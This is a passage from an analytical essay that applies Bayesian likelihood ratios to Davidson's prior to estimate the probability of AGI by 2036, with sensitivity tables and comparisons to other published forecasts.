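They aren't quite independent, because company leaders form their beliefs partly from the same results. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes part of his growing confidence to progress in AI agents. A forecaster who has already counted that progress should give less weight to his change of mind.

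The joint-ratio rule deals with this by asking how probable the companies' conduct is given the capability results. In the central case, the leaders originally had a 0.8 probability of expecting AGI soon if it arrives by 2036, and 0.6 if it doesn't. The 0.6 allowed for some of the overlap, but probably too little. Once we assume that the leaders have seen systems improve this fast, the author puts the two probabilities at 0.85 and 0.75. The conduct is still about 3.4 times as probable if they hold the belief as if they don't, so its ratio becomes

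(0.85 × 3.4 + 0.15) / (0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25) = 1.09

The same two probabilities move the low ratio from 0.8 to 0.9. In the high case, changing the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.95 and 0.75 lowers the ratio from 1.7 to 1.2. All three ratios move toward 1, so the allowance for overlap raises the low estimate slightly and lowers the other two.

| Case | Prior odds | Capability ratio | Company ratio | Total ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior |
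|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, as if independent | 0.0271 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.043 | 4% |
| Central, as if independent | 0.0271 | 6 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 0.195 | 16% |
| High, as if independent | 0.0271 | 17 | 1.7 | 28.9 | 0.783 | 44% |
| Low, overlap removed | 0.0271 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.049 | 5% |
| Central, overlap removed | 0.0271 | 6 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 0.179 | 15% |
| High, overlap removed | 0.0271 | 17 | 1.2 | 20.4 | 0.553 | 36% |

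Accounting for the overlap barely changes the central estimate because the companies' conduct was weak evidence, but it lowers the high estimate by eight percentage points. No case reaches 50%, which would require a total likelihood ratio of 37.

### Starting from computing power

Davidson's prior based on computing power is easier to follow if we count doublings instead of 1% increases.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecaster starts as if 299 years of research had already failed. At the 4.3% yearly growth Davidson assumes for a typical field, total research would double about 18 times in that period. Each doubling counts as about five doublings of computing power, which gives 91 imaginary failed doublings of computing power.

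The actual count of doublings starts from the computing power that $1 bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing power had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. Together these amount to about 59 doublings. Davidson's lower assumption for 2036, a training run costing $100 million, adds another 11. The probability of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020, is 11 / (91 + 59 + 11), or 7%, which matches his figure.

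His data end with GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to measure training). To bring the prior up to date, the author assumes that the largest run by the end of 2026 used about 10^27, or 12 more doublings. That would already exceed Davidson's lower assumption for 2036. The author also assumes another 10 doublings by 2036, which is close to Davidson's higher assumption of a $100 billion run. The prior is then

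10 / (91 + 59 + 12 + 10) = 10/172, or about 5.8%

It would be 3% with only 5 more doublings and 11% with 20.

Switching from the calendar-year prior to this one multiplies the odds of AGI by about 2.3, which accounts for the whole effect of the growth in computing power. A forecaster who started at 5.8% and then applied a likelihood ratio of 2 because training runs are thousands of times larger than in 2020 would reach 11%, but would be counting the growth twice. The prior takes the amount of computing power in each year as given, so the growth has a probability of 1 whether or not AGI arrives, and its likelihood ratio is 1.

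Past growth lowers this prior slightly, and only future growth raises it. The 12 doublings since GPT-3 count as 12 failed attempts, and without them the chance of AGI from 10 more doublings would be 10/160, or 6.3%.

Capital spending needs the same care because it pays for the computing power. Someone who takes the growth in computing power as given already knows roughly how much companies are spending, so the estimate excludes spending from the evidence about company conduct. This lowers the central company ratio from 1.09 to 1.05 and leaves the low and high ratios unchanged after rounding.

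The capability ratios can stay, because they already exclude growth in research and computing power. The calendar-year estimate of 15% therefore doesn't account for growth in computing power at all.

| Case | Prior odds | Capability ratio | Company ratio | Total ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0617 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.111 | 10% |
| Central | 0.0617 | 6 | 1.05 | 6.3 | 0.389 | 28% |
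| High | 0.0617 | 17 | 1.2 | 20.4 | 1.259 | 56% |

### The inputs that matter most

The next table starts from the central calendar-year estimate of 15%, with the overlap removed, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Central value | Alternatives | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ratio | 6 | 2 or 17 | 6% or 34% |
| First-trial probability | 1/300 | 1/1,000 or 1/100 | 6% or 28% |
| What counts as a trial | A calendar year | Growth in research or in computing power | 26% or 28% |
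| Share of "not by 2036" that falls in 2037–2060 | 20% | 44% or 6% | 10% or 23% |
| Virtual successes | 1 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Start of AI research | 1956 | 2000 | 17% |
| Company ratio | 1.1 | 0.9 or 1.2 | 13% or 16% |

The capability ratio and the first-trial probability affect the estimate most, followed by the choice of trial. The estimate is less than 2% with the first-trial probability and both ratios at their low values, and 55% with all three at their high values.

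Epoch AI's explainer gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability, but that figure is his calendar-year probability of AGI by 2036. Entering 4% in the formula would raise the prior from 2.6% to 9.6% and the posterior from 15% to 41%.

The fourth row shows an inconsistency in the calculation. The capability ratio of 6 assumes that if AGI doesn't arrive by 2036, there is a 20% chance that it arrives by 2060, but the calendar-year prior implies only 24/403, or 6%. A forecaster who uses Davidson's prior throughout should therefore use a capability ratio of about 10, which gives 23%. The estimate uses 20% because many forecasters think AGI is much more likely to arrive around the middle of the century than Davidson's prior implies. But those forecasters should probably doubt the prior for the next ten years too.

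New evidence about AI can improve the estimate of the capability ratio but has little bearing on the first-trial probability, which comes from the history of other technologies. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. That favours a ratio above 6, since the results surprised even people who followed the field. But Naam's finding that AI does much worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google favours a lower ratio.

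Todd also writes that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly, and that what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. This suggests that their beliefs deserve more weight than the central case gives them, at least over short periods. The same may not be true over ten years, and even the high company ratio adds only about one point to the central estimate.

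### A short forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. They define it as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and say it could automate all white-collar work. Their definition is about as demanding as Davidson's definition of AGI, though it doesn't mention cost. Any such system would probably become cheap enough to meet Davidson's definition before 2036, so their probability of AGI by then must be at least about as high.

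Reaching 35% from the calendar-year prior requires a total likelihood ratio of 20, and reaching 65% requires 69. The ratio of 20 is close to the high case in the first table, but 69 is far above it, and both are for a deadline nine years earlier. Much of the gap may exist because Lifland and colleagues did not start from Davidson's prior.

METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single influence on their forecast. From it, they calculated that AI was speeding up the company's progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

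To turn this into a likelihood ratio, suppose a rival model had given the speed-up a 40% chance. If the speed-up were certain, the evidence would favour the rival by at least 10 to 1. But METR's estimate was uncertain. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 90% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The report then has probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48 under the rival model and 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.23 under the original one, so the ratio falls from 10 to about 2.

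Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of their update but thinks some people are overreacting. He gives less than a 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. That milestone is easier to reach than Davidson's AGI, which must also handle virtually every other cognitive task. Zvi also complains that people use "timelines" for different milestones.

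### A long forecast

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expects AGI much later, with a median year of 2050, according to Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). The panel's latest survey covered AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). LEAP defines AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Davidson's definition allows fewer exceptions and no extra cost, so AGI as he defines it should arrive later, if anything.

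A median year doesn't determine the probability of AGI by 2036, but we can make a rough conversion by assuming that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year from 2027, if it hasn't already arrived, and an even chance of arriving by the end of 2050. The chance by the end of 2036 is then 1 − 0.5^(10/24), or about 25%. It would be lower if the panel expects the yearly chance to rise over time, and lower again under Davidson's stricter definition. But 25% is above the central calendar-year estimate of 15%, and reaching it from the 2.6% prior takes a total likelihood ratio of about 12, so even a 2050 median can imply a large update from Davidson's prior.

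The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of forecaster. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which analysed answers from 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. The same rough conversion turns the first answer into a 35% chance by 2036 and the second into 9%. AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording probably contribute.
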